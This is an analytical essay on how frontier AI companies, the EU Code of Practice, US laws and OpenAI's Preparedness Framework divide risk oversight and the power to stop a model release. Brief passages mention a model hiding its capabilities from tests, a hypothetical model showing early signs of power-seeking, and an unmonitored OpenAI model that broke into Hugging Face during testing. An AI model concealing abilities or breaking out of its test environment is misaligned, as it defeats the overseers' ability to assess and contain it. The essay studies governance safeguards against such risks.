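He states the condition only for lawyers and compliance staff and does not discuss who may stop a release. If it applied to everyone, however, it would have an odd result for the safety reviewer. She is in the second line as long as she can only write a memo against a launch. If the company then requires her signature for every release, she gains decision power and joins the head of product in the first line. The company then needs somebody else to challenge the launches she approves.

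This makes some sense, because a person who signs off on a model shares responsibility for what it does and may be slow to admit later that she should have refused. But a strict reading would leave the second line with only the power to advise and escalate. It would also conflict with banking, where risk staff could hold powers to restrict or refuse without counting as part of the business.

A company could use the strict reading to argue that its safety reviewers must have no power to block a launch if they are to remain independent. The argument works only if withholding consent is a decision in the same sense as choosing to launch, and Schuett does not say whether it is.

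### Three arguments and the missing evidence

Schuett argues that the three lines model could close gaps in a company's coverage of risks. A gap can arise when nobody is responsible for a risk, when two teams each think the other is handling it, or when the person in charge lacks the time or knowledge. The company may then judge a system acceptable without examining its worst danger. Under the model, the company assigns each risk to the people closest to it, and the auditors look for any gaps that remain.

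Schuett responds to the possible objection that such gaps are rare or trivial by pointing to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures that includes several cases classed as moderate or severe. He concedes that no public data show how many of them came from unclear responsibilities. He also argues that a company needs both capable people and structure, in response to the objection that people matter more. In the preprint he called it "likely" that the model would uncover some gaps, but he softened this to "plausible" in the journal version.

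Schuett also expects the three lines of defence model to expose ineffective risk management practices. A company may rely on one list of known risks and miss the rest, or protect an AI model against misuse by customers but overlook that someone could steal it before release. He considers this one of the best arguments for the three lines model, because some of these faults would go unnoticed without a deliberate search. He rejects the reply that companies are already careful when the stakes are high, and in the journal version he cites Anthropic's account of its difficulties in evaluating its models. Some companies might say they already have people who do the work of internal auditors, but as far as he knew, checking risk management was not these people's main job, and they were not independent of management.

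Schuett's last argument is that internal audit gives the board a source of information separate from executives. Directors who don't work at the company full-time otherwise depend on what executives tell them. The board can act on what it learns, because it can replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety. Outside auditors could also inform the board, but companies may hide sensitive research from them. Schuett accepts that internal auditors in other industries have sometimes intervened too late or sided with management. He blames the way companies set up the function, and expects the largest improvement at research labs that have no internal auditors yet.

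The arguments about bad practices and the board are mostly arguments for internal audit. The second line has a large role only in the argument about gaps, where it supports the managers who own the risk. Together, the three arguments provide good reasons to hire auditors but little guidance on how much power a chief risk officer needs.

Schuett found no high-quality study that tested whether the model reduces risks to an acceptable level, keeps managers and directors informed about them, or helps companies comply with rules on risk. There is some research on internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 heads of internal audit in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same companies, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. A study of the 500 largest Danish companies linked first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, which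 does not measure harm to outsiders. The American bank studies did not test the model either, because they measured the standing of risk officers rather than the use of three lines.

He offers several explanations for the lack of evidence. Researchers cannot easily run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, and they may prefer to study financial results, which interest practitioners more. Companies are also hard to compare because they apply the model so differently. A footnote in the preprint credits this point to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The scandals and crises that occurred despite the model are weak evidence against it. Its popularity is some evidence in its favour, but only weak evidence, because companies may keep it out of habit.

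Schuett concludes that AI companies should ask how to apply the model effectively rather than whether it is effective. This is reasonable advice for a company that has little to lose by trying, but it is less helpful to a regulator who is considering making the model compulsory and would have to justify the cost.

### What internal auditors could add

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, examined the third line more closely. Based on public information, he thought the leading developers had no chief risk officer, board risk committee or internal audit function. He also explained that a board needs reports from both a chief risk officer, who tells the directors how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive, who tells them how far to trust that estimate. If the risk officer reports that a model is safe, for example, the auditor might add that the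 tests behind the report were flawed.

Tests can mislead because a company may never test for a particular ability, or because a model may behave differently in the laboratory than in the outside world. A sufficiently capable model might even hide what it can do. Schuett also notes that the people who build a model, and want to release it, often run the tests during training. Internal auditors could question how the company chose its tests and sit in when staff discuss the results.

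He saw the same pressure in the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then. All three policies committed the companies to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Because a pause would be extremely expensive, the people who apply such a policy have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. The commitment can therefore fail without anyone openly breaking it. Auditors could interview staff and read the documents to find out whether the company had applied its policy seriously or treated it as a formality.

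Schuett adds that employees could bring concerns to the internal auditors. He imagines an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who threatens to fire her if she speaks up. Internal audit is independent of the research lead and could take the matter to the board without making sensitive details public.

Schuett also lists among the drawbacks that auditors would slow the company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Auditors might well have found flaws in its methods and told the board, which might have ordered an investigation and a repeat of the assessment. This could have delayed the release by weeks or months. In this account, internal audit can prompt a delay but cannot impose one, because the board decides what happens after the auditors report. Schuett also warns that senior managers can gain informal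 influence over auditors, and that few people know both auditing and advanced AI.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices involved in creating such a function. Auditors can examine the models themselves, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions, including its release gates, escalation and controls on overrides. For example, an auditor could check whether every launch in the past year had the required approval and who had overruled an objection.

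Gomez and colleagues expect audits of decision-making to be the cheapest and to stay valid longest, because they think companies seldom change their governance structures. Schuett was less sure, and said that AI developers' safety practices and governance structures keep changing. In either case, a yearly audit could come too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could find a faulty release check only after three models had gone through it. They therefore also consider quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits, which would take more of the development and safety teams' time.

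*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar function for a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. An inspector general, the usual internal auditor of an American federal agency, could fill the role.

### What experts said in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked specialists what companies that aim to build AGI should do. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents said how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 50 statements, some of them optional.

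| Statement | Answers | Agreed | Of which strongly | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| Have a risk committee on the board | 37 | 81.1% | 54.1% | 10.8% |
| Have an internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Have at least two people make critical decisions | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 7.9% |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 51 | 92.2% | 74.5% | 0% |

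Only one respondent disagreed with the statement on a chief risk officer. That statement described the officer as a senior executive responsible for risk management and did not mention independence or any power over a release. The statement on internal audit was stricter and required a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. The result for the risk officer is evidence of support for creating the post, but it does not show how much independence or power respondents thought the officer should have.

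Support for pausing was higher than for any of the three structures, but the survey had no question about who should order the pause. In a list of extra suggestions, one respondent came close to this issue by proposing that companies have controls to prevent any single person or group from deploying an advanced system after a governance body has found it potentially harmful or illegal. Another respondent suggested adopting the three lines model.

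On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement in the survey, slightly more than agreed with the statements on a chief risk officer and a board committee. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement. It is easier to favour "a chief risk officer" than a named official who can delay a launch by a month. The researchers also chose the invitees, mostly people who already worked on AI safety and governance, and about half of those who replied worked at AI companies. The survey took place in spring 2023, before the companies had published the safety policies that now govern their releases.

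### Advisers and thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries to describe how an AI company should handle risk. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a research organisation. The paper covers the second line in more detail than earlier work, recommending a senior executive, often known as a chief risk officer, who is accountable for the process and has a central risk team to challenge management and track risks. This executive is "not a risk owner making risk decisions themselves". Senior managers own the risks and decide whether to go ahead, under rules set in advance, while the board oversees them and auditors test the system.

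Campos and colleagues separate advice from decisions to avoid a conflict of interest. Managers face deadlines and performance targets, and an adviser with a stake in their decisions might give way to the same pressures. This reasoning supports keeping the risk officer out of launch scheduling, but it less clearly rules out giving her the power to stop a launch. A risk officer who can refuse a launch, but cannot order one, gains nothing from approving it unless her pay or career depends on the result.

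The executive is therefore an adviser, but the framework also relies on thresholds. A company first sets a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk it will not exceed. It then chooses a *key risk indicator*, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, and a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. Each risk threshold has a matching control threshold. In one hypothetical example, a score of 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, requires a specified level of security. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1%.

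If the company cannot meet the required level of control, it must pause development until it can. This duty applies during training as well as before release. Campos and colleagues want companies to do most of the preparation before the final training run, partly because safeguards can take a long time to build.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published policies, also separates advisers from deciders. Under the heading "Advisory and Challenge", it scores companies on whether they have an executive risk officer with enough resources and a committee that advises management on risk. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% on the first and 0% on the second. Its policy does describe a governance board, made up of its general counsel and three executives for responsible AI and technology risk, that oversees all work on frontier models.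 Such a board may have more power than an adviser, so the low scores do not prove that G42 has weaker checks.

Thresholds reduce the need for a powerful risk officer only if everyone accepts the measurements. Suppose a company requires its filters to block at least 99% of dangerous requests. The safety reviewer tries 1,000 requests and the filters block 985, or 98.5%, so the launch has to wait. The head of product objects that ten of the 15 requests that got through were unrealistic. Without those ten, the filters blocked 985 of 990, or 99.5%, and the model passes, so whoever decides which requests count also decides, in effect, whether to launch.

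Campos and colleagues limit such disputes by asking independent third parties to vet the test methods and run their own tests. This works best if the company settles on the method before anyone sees the results. If the third parties and the product team still disagree, senior managers make the final decision, and the risk officer can only object.

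## The EU Code of Practice and its American counterparts

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Its Safety and Security chapter divides responsibility for risk much as the three lines model does, and it calls for an executive who does not run research or product development to monitor how the company handles risk. The chapter does not give that executive the power to stop a release. American state laws, and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, give less detail about who should monitor risk inside a company.

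The code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the small number of companies whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, includes a statement in which the independent experts who led the drafting say they had assumed the chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

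### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 asks companies to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. It doesn't use the term "three lines", but the match is close.

| Responsibility | Place in the three lines model | Who holds it | Lighter version for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Governing body | A board committee, or an independent council or board | One board member may hold most of it |
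| Ownership | First line | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers under them | None |
| Support and monitoring | Second line | At least one executive who does not run research or product development | At least one executive; no mention of separation |
| Assurance | Third line | For example, a chief audit executive, with an internal audit function and outside auditors as appropriate | The board itself assesses the process periodically |

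The people whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own it. They manage the risk and lead the response to serious incidents. The chapter lets companies divide ultimate responsibility between several executives, which Schuett had advised against.

The most important rule for the second line is that the executive in charge of support and monitoring may not also run research, product development or any other core part of the business that could create systemic risk. A head of research therefore cannot be the only executive who monitors the risks of that research. The chapter's examples of executives who could hold the monitoring role are a chief risk officer and a vice president for the company's safety and security framework.

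The rule is harder to apply to an executive who leads safety research. The measure does not distinguish between a team that helps train the models and one that only tests finished models, so a company could read it in its own favour.

The monitoring executive's duties include conducting risk assessments. This puts her in a stronger position than the second line at Credit Suisse, which relied on the business for some of its figures. But the executives who own the risk also manage the assessment process. The two groups may therefore disagree about the same model, and the measure does not specify whose assessment prevails.

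The separation rule also doesn't protect the executive's job or pay. She may report to a chief executive who badly wants the launch and may be able to dismiss her. Under British guidance for large banks, the board would have to approve her dismissal. The nearest equivalent in the chapter is Measure 8.3, under which companies promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include incentives and enough independence to discourage staff from taking excessive risks, and no retaliation against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Companies have to promote the culture, but these are only examples of what it might look like.

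Measure 8.2 requires the company's governing bodies to see that everyone with one of the four responsibilities gets appropriate staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team may have to run a model thousands of times to test it, on chips that the research teams also want. If the monitoring executive has to ask the head of research for those chips, he can weaken her tests without refusing any of her requests. The measure sets no minimum amounts, so she would still have to argue about what is appropriate.

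The lighter rules apply to small and medium-sized firms and to "small mid-caps", the next size up. They don't repeat the separation rule for the monitoring role, so a founder who runs research could apparently also hold that role. A company of 40 people may have only two or three executives, so this is understandable. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a small company with wealthy investors might train one as capable as a large company's.

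### How binding the separation rule is

Signing the code is voluntary. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, and the European Commission now lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 8.1. TechInformed noted that the early list had no Chinese companies.

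Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. He has a point about company structure, because Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention a separate risk executive. The article requires companies to test the most advanced models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Meta must still meet these duties, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

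A company that signs the Code has some freedom in how it assigns responsibilities. Measure 8.1 requires it to define them clearly at all levels of the organisation. The detailed arrangements, including the separation rule, are in a second part of the measure that acts as a safe harbour. A company that follows all of them, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. A signatory whose head of research also monitors risk would lose that presumption, but it could still try to persuade the regulator that its responsibilities are clear.

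Companies that sign the code could expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines, the trade news service MLex reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the possible enforcement actions. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

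The Commission uses these powers against companies. An executive who has lost an argument about a launch cannot order a recall, but she could report her concerns to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most advanced models. The drafters thought existing protection for whistleblowers like her was too limited and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for them.

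### Who decides whether a model may proceed

The chapter's rule on stopping is in Commitment 4. A company must first define how much risk it will accept. For most risks, it does this with measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also allow a safety margin, because tests can miss what a model can do and users may get around the safeguards.

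Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first make them acceptable. If necessary, it must hold the model back, restrict access to it or recall it. It must add safeguards and then reassess the risks.

This rule is a release gate, because a company cannot launch a model without finding that the risks are acceptable. The rule also applies to development and to the company's own use of the model, though the evidence may be thinner at those stages. A company must complete a full assessment at least before it puts the model on the market, but during development it may rely on lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points it chooses.

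All these duties fall on the company as a whole. Measure 4.2 does not name the person who decides whether the risks are acceptable. Measure 8.1 does not give that decision to the monitoring executive, and neither commitment gives her the power to stop a release.

Suppose the safety reviewer from the earlier example is now the monitoring executive. Her company has decided not to release any model that could help a beginner break into a hospital's network without strong safeguards. She thinks the new model reaches that level of capability once the safety margin is included. The head of product, who owns the risk, thinks it falls just short. If the company's rules leave the decision to him, he can accept the risk and launch on Monday. The division of responsibilities would still satisfy Measure 8.1. The AI Office might later conclude that he had misapplied the company's criteria, but customers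 would already have the model.

The IIA added "challenge" to the second line's tasks in 2020, but Measure 8.1 does not use the word. It appears in Measure 8.3, which lists staff being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk as one sign of a healthy risk culture. The chapter comes closest to giving the monitoring executive the power to advise, the first of the four grades of power.

The Code's reporting requirements give the second-line safety officer some support. Before release, each company has to prepare a report for the AI Office that justifies its view of the risks in detail, sets out the conditions under which that view would no longer hold, and describes how the company decided to proceed. A chief executive who has to explain the decision to a regulator may hesitate to ignore a strong objection. But the chapter does not expressly require the company to report who disagreed,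 and the AI Office does not approve releases in advance. It normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, though it may accept a shorter interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days later.

A company can give its monitoring executive more power than the chapter requires, and the chapter's rules would then help her keep it. Each signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk and commits to following it. At least once a year after a model's release, the signatory must review whether it has followed the framework and record any failures and the reasons for them. If the framework requires the monitoring executive's signature before any model launches, a launch without it would be a breach that the AI Office could investigate. The company could rewrite its framework to remove this requirement, but it would have to record the change, explain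 it and give the AI Office the new version.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works in a similar way but prescribes much less about a company's organisation. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe internal governance practices and how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

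The California law leaves the choice of those practices to the company. It does not require a risk executive outside research and product development, an internal audit function or a risk committee of the board. A company could let its head of product assess a model and approve its release, as long as it followed its published framework. If that framework gave the safety lead the final say, the company would have to comply or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

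SB 53 helps the second line more through its whistleblower protections, which cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A safety reviewer can therefore escalate a disagreement without her manager's permission. But the company does not have to delay a release until the directors read her report, which may take up to three months to reach them.

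New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely resembles the California law but gives companies less time to report safety incidents. Both laws rely on a published framework and let the company decide who monitors the managers who own the risk.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which provide the assurance that the California law leaves out. Auditors could discover that a company had released two models without the approval its own rules required, but they would have less to object to if those rules allowed the head of product to approve his own launches. Auditors can tell the board or the public that the second line is weak, but an audit does not create a second line. Annual audits may also come too late, as Gomez and colleagues warned.

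### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta signed this pledge on internal controls a year after it refused the European code.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" the companies agreed to. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. The company will empower an internal team to make sure the controls work and any problems are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board will oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

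The internal controls belong to the first line, the board committee acts as the governing body, and the external auditor provides assurance from outside the company. The internal team is harder to place. It checks that controls "are operating as intended", which resembles internal audit, and the clause on the board committee refers to internal auditors. But the team must also ensure that the company fixes any problems, which is usually a job for management and so for the first or second line. If one team does both, it may end up auditing repairs it supervised.

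The quoted clauses do not require the team's head to be independent of research and product development, whichever line the team belongs to. They also contain no equivalent of Measure 4.2. A company promises to fix the problems it finds, but not to delay a model's release until it has fixed them. It could release a model days after the team reports a faulty filter, and repair the filter in the following weeks.

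Much depends on the details that the companies add. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the document does not establish a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. These commitments might produce the first comparable descriptions of how the six companies check their own controls. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their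 sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight is becoming harder as models grow more powerful.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a more definite second-line role. Her National AI Charter Act would give each AI company an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal, modelled on the licensing of national banks, would also require companies to get federal approval before releasing a high-risk system. Jayapal released an outline on 1 October but had not introduced a bill by late November.

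### Proposals to let the government or a court block a release

Other American proposals would put the power to stop a model outside the company, but none had become law by early December 2026. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown, was still in a House committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The American AI Security Act, which was before two House committees, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts it with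 President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which creates a voluntary testing scheme and rules out mandatory licensing under it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more measures that would let the government block dangerous models: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a licence for each advanced model, a revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. Anthropic has lobbied for a narrower bill, under which the Commerce Department would take its evidence to a federal judge. The judge could halt a release if it risked $1 billion in damage or the death or injury of more than 50 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes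 the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain because Republicans will still hold the White House.

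## OpenAI: who recommends, who decides and who can delay

At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends whether to release a potentially dangerous model, and the chief executive decides. The group acts as a second line but cannot stop a release. A board committee can delay or halt one, but its directors do not run the company and can act on a problem only after they learn of it.

### Which rules are current

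The main rules are in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on the most severe risks from its models. OpenAI issued a trial version in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and the second version in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

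In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the text, mostly from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons for the rewrite. An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking.

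OpenAI seems not to have published a third version of its framework by early December. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the highest level and still linked to the April 2025 framework. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described new safety practices for training runs and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The 2025 text is therefore the latest full account of who decides. In that text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the highest level, but it apparently did not do so before Astra reached it.

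### From test results to a decision

The Preparedness Framework covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself.

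Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. It reaches *Critical* if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

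Suppose the safety reviewer from the earlier example works at OpenAI and sits on its Safety Advisory Group. Before the release planned for Monday, staff run automated tests on the new model and compare the results with scores set in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold. They send the results to the group in a *Capabilities Report*. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, for instance by outside testers. It bases its decision on the scores together with other evidence, such as weaknesses in the tests.

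If the model has reached High, the group also needs a *Safeguards Report*, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This instruction is sensible when a filter needs a small repair, but it also encourages the group to look for a way to launch.

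The recommendation then goes to OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for "the CEO or a person designated by them". This person makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". If the reviewer and her colleagues recommend against Monday's release but the chief executive thinks the filters are good enough, the model goes out on Monday. The framework does not prevent him from designating the head of product to decide.

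OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions constrain OpenAI, but it judges for itself whether it has met them.

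The procedure is less complete before release. It covers powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and a model rated High for hacking needs safeguards against acting on its own before large-scale internal use. But a model still in development comes under the framework only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest it could already pose a severe risk, and those forecasts can be wrong. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

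In February 2026 the rule on internal use caused a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without following its own safety commitments, which California law had made binding. OpenAI denied this. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The text supports either reading, since it lists the safeguards without that condition but mentions long-range autonomy when it explains the risk. The advisory group can give its view of such a passage, but the chief executive makes the final decision unless the board intervenes.

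### Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group

The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which he can renew. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate. A member who opposes a launch can lose her seat within a year if the chief executive she opposed does not renew her term. At a British bank, the board should approve the removal of the chief risk officer.

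The framework does not name the members but describes them as a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them "internal safety leaders". Neither description excludes people who also run research or product development, or who helped train the model under review.

The EU code, which OpenAI signed, calls for at least one executive outside research and product development to monitor risk. The Frontier Governance Framework does not identify one. It mentions a chief compliance officer, a general counsel and a head of preparedness only as people who may propose changes to it. The public document is a summary of the framework OpenAI wrote for the code, so the full version may name someone. In Europe, the directors of the subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee risk, but OpenAI does not say whether they could refuse to release a model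 that the parent company had approved.

The advisory group also cannot delay a decision by withholding its recommendation. OpenAI wrote that leadership can decide without the group and that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group therefore has only one of the four grades of power, the power to advise. Its advice goes directly to the company's top leadership, however, which puts it in a stronger position than a reviewer whose advice reaches only the head of product.

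She may have had a better route to the board under the 2023 rules. Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, a summary of press coverage, reported that the group's recommendations went to leadership and the board simultaneously. Under the 2025 text they go to leadership, and the board's committee can ask for reports. If the summary is right, OpenAI stopped sending the recommendations to the board automatically. Any employee can still report a suspected violation of the framework, but a chief executive who overrules the group has not violated it.

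The group's advice also depends on who runs the tests. In the 2023 version, a dedicated Preparedness team ran them and reported regularly to the group. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the people who built a model also tested it, the group would depend on them for its evidence, much as Credit Suisse's second line depended on the business.

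### How the board's committee gained its power

When OpenAI introduced the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, its board had the right to reverse the chief executive's decisions. The board kept this right in the 2025 version, which allows the directors to "reverse a decision" or order a different course if necessary.

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made it responsible for "making recommendations to the full Board on critical safety and security decisions" (OpenAI, 2024), so it could only advise. Its members included four directors, one of them the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five employees: Pachocki, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Altman therefore helped oversee decisions that the framework assigned to him, and Pachocki helped oversee the research he led.

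In September 2024, after the committee had reviewed the company's safety practices, OpenAI made it an independent board committee. Altman and the other employees left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "performs oversight of major model releases".

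At that stage OpenAI could still have withdrawn the authority it had granted. That became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, investigated the restructuring and negotiated conditions before letting it proceed.

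California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). His agreement with OpenAI is binding and requires an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the committee can require additional safeguards and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Kolter did not join the company's board but received the right to observe its meetings.

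No executive can override the committee, so its power to halt a release is a veto. This power is also broader than any the advisory group has, because the committee can halt a release without showing that a model has crossed a threshold.

| Body | Place in the three lines model | Role in a release | Grade of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and product teams | First line | Build the model and its safeguards | None over the final decision |
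| Safety Advisory Group | Second line, though members may also do first-line work | Reviews the reports and makes a recommendation | Advice |
| Chief executive or designated person | Management, above the first two lines | Approves or rejects | Makes the decision and can overrule the group |
| Safety and Security Committee | Governing body | Reviews decisions, requires reports, can delay or halt a release | Veto |
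| Full board | Governing body | Can reverse a decision | Veto |

The table has no third line of defence because neither framework describes an internal audit team that checks release decisions. OpenAI commissions outside audits of its computer security, but these would not reveal whether the chief executive had ignored the advisory group.

In November 2026 OpenAI brought in outside assessors for its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would have access to unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

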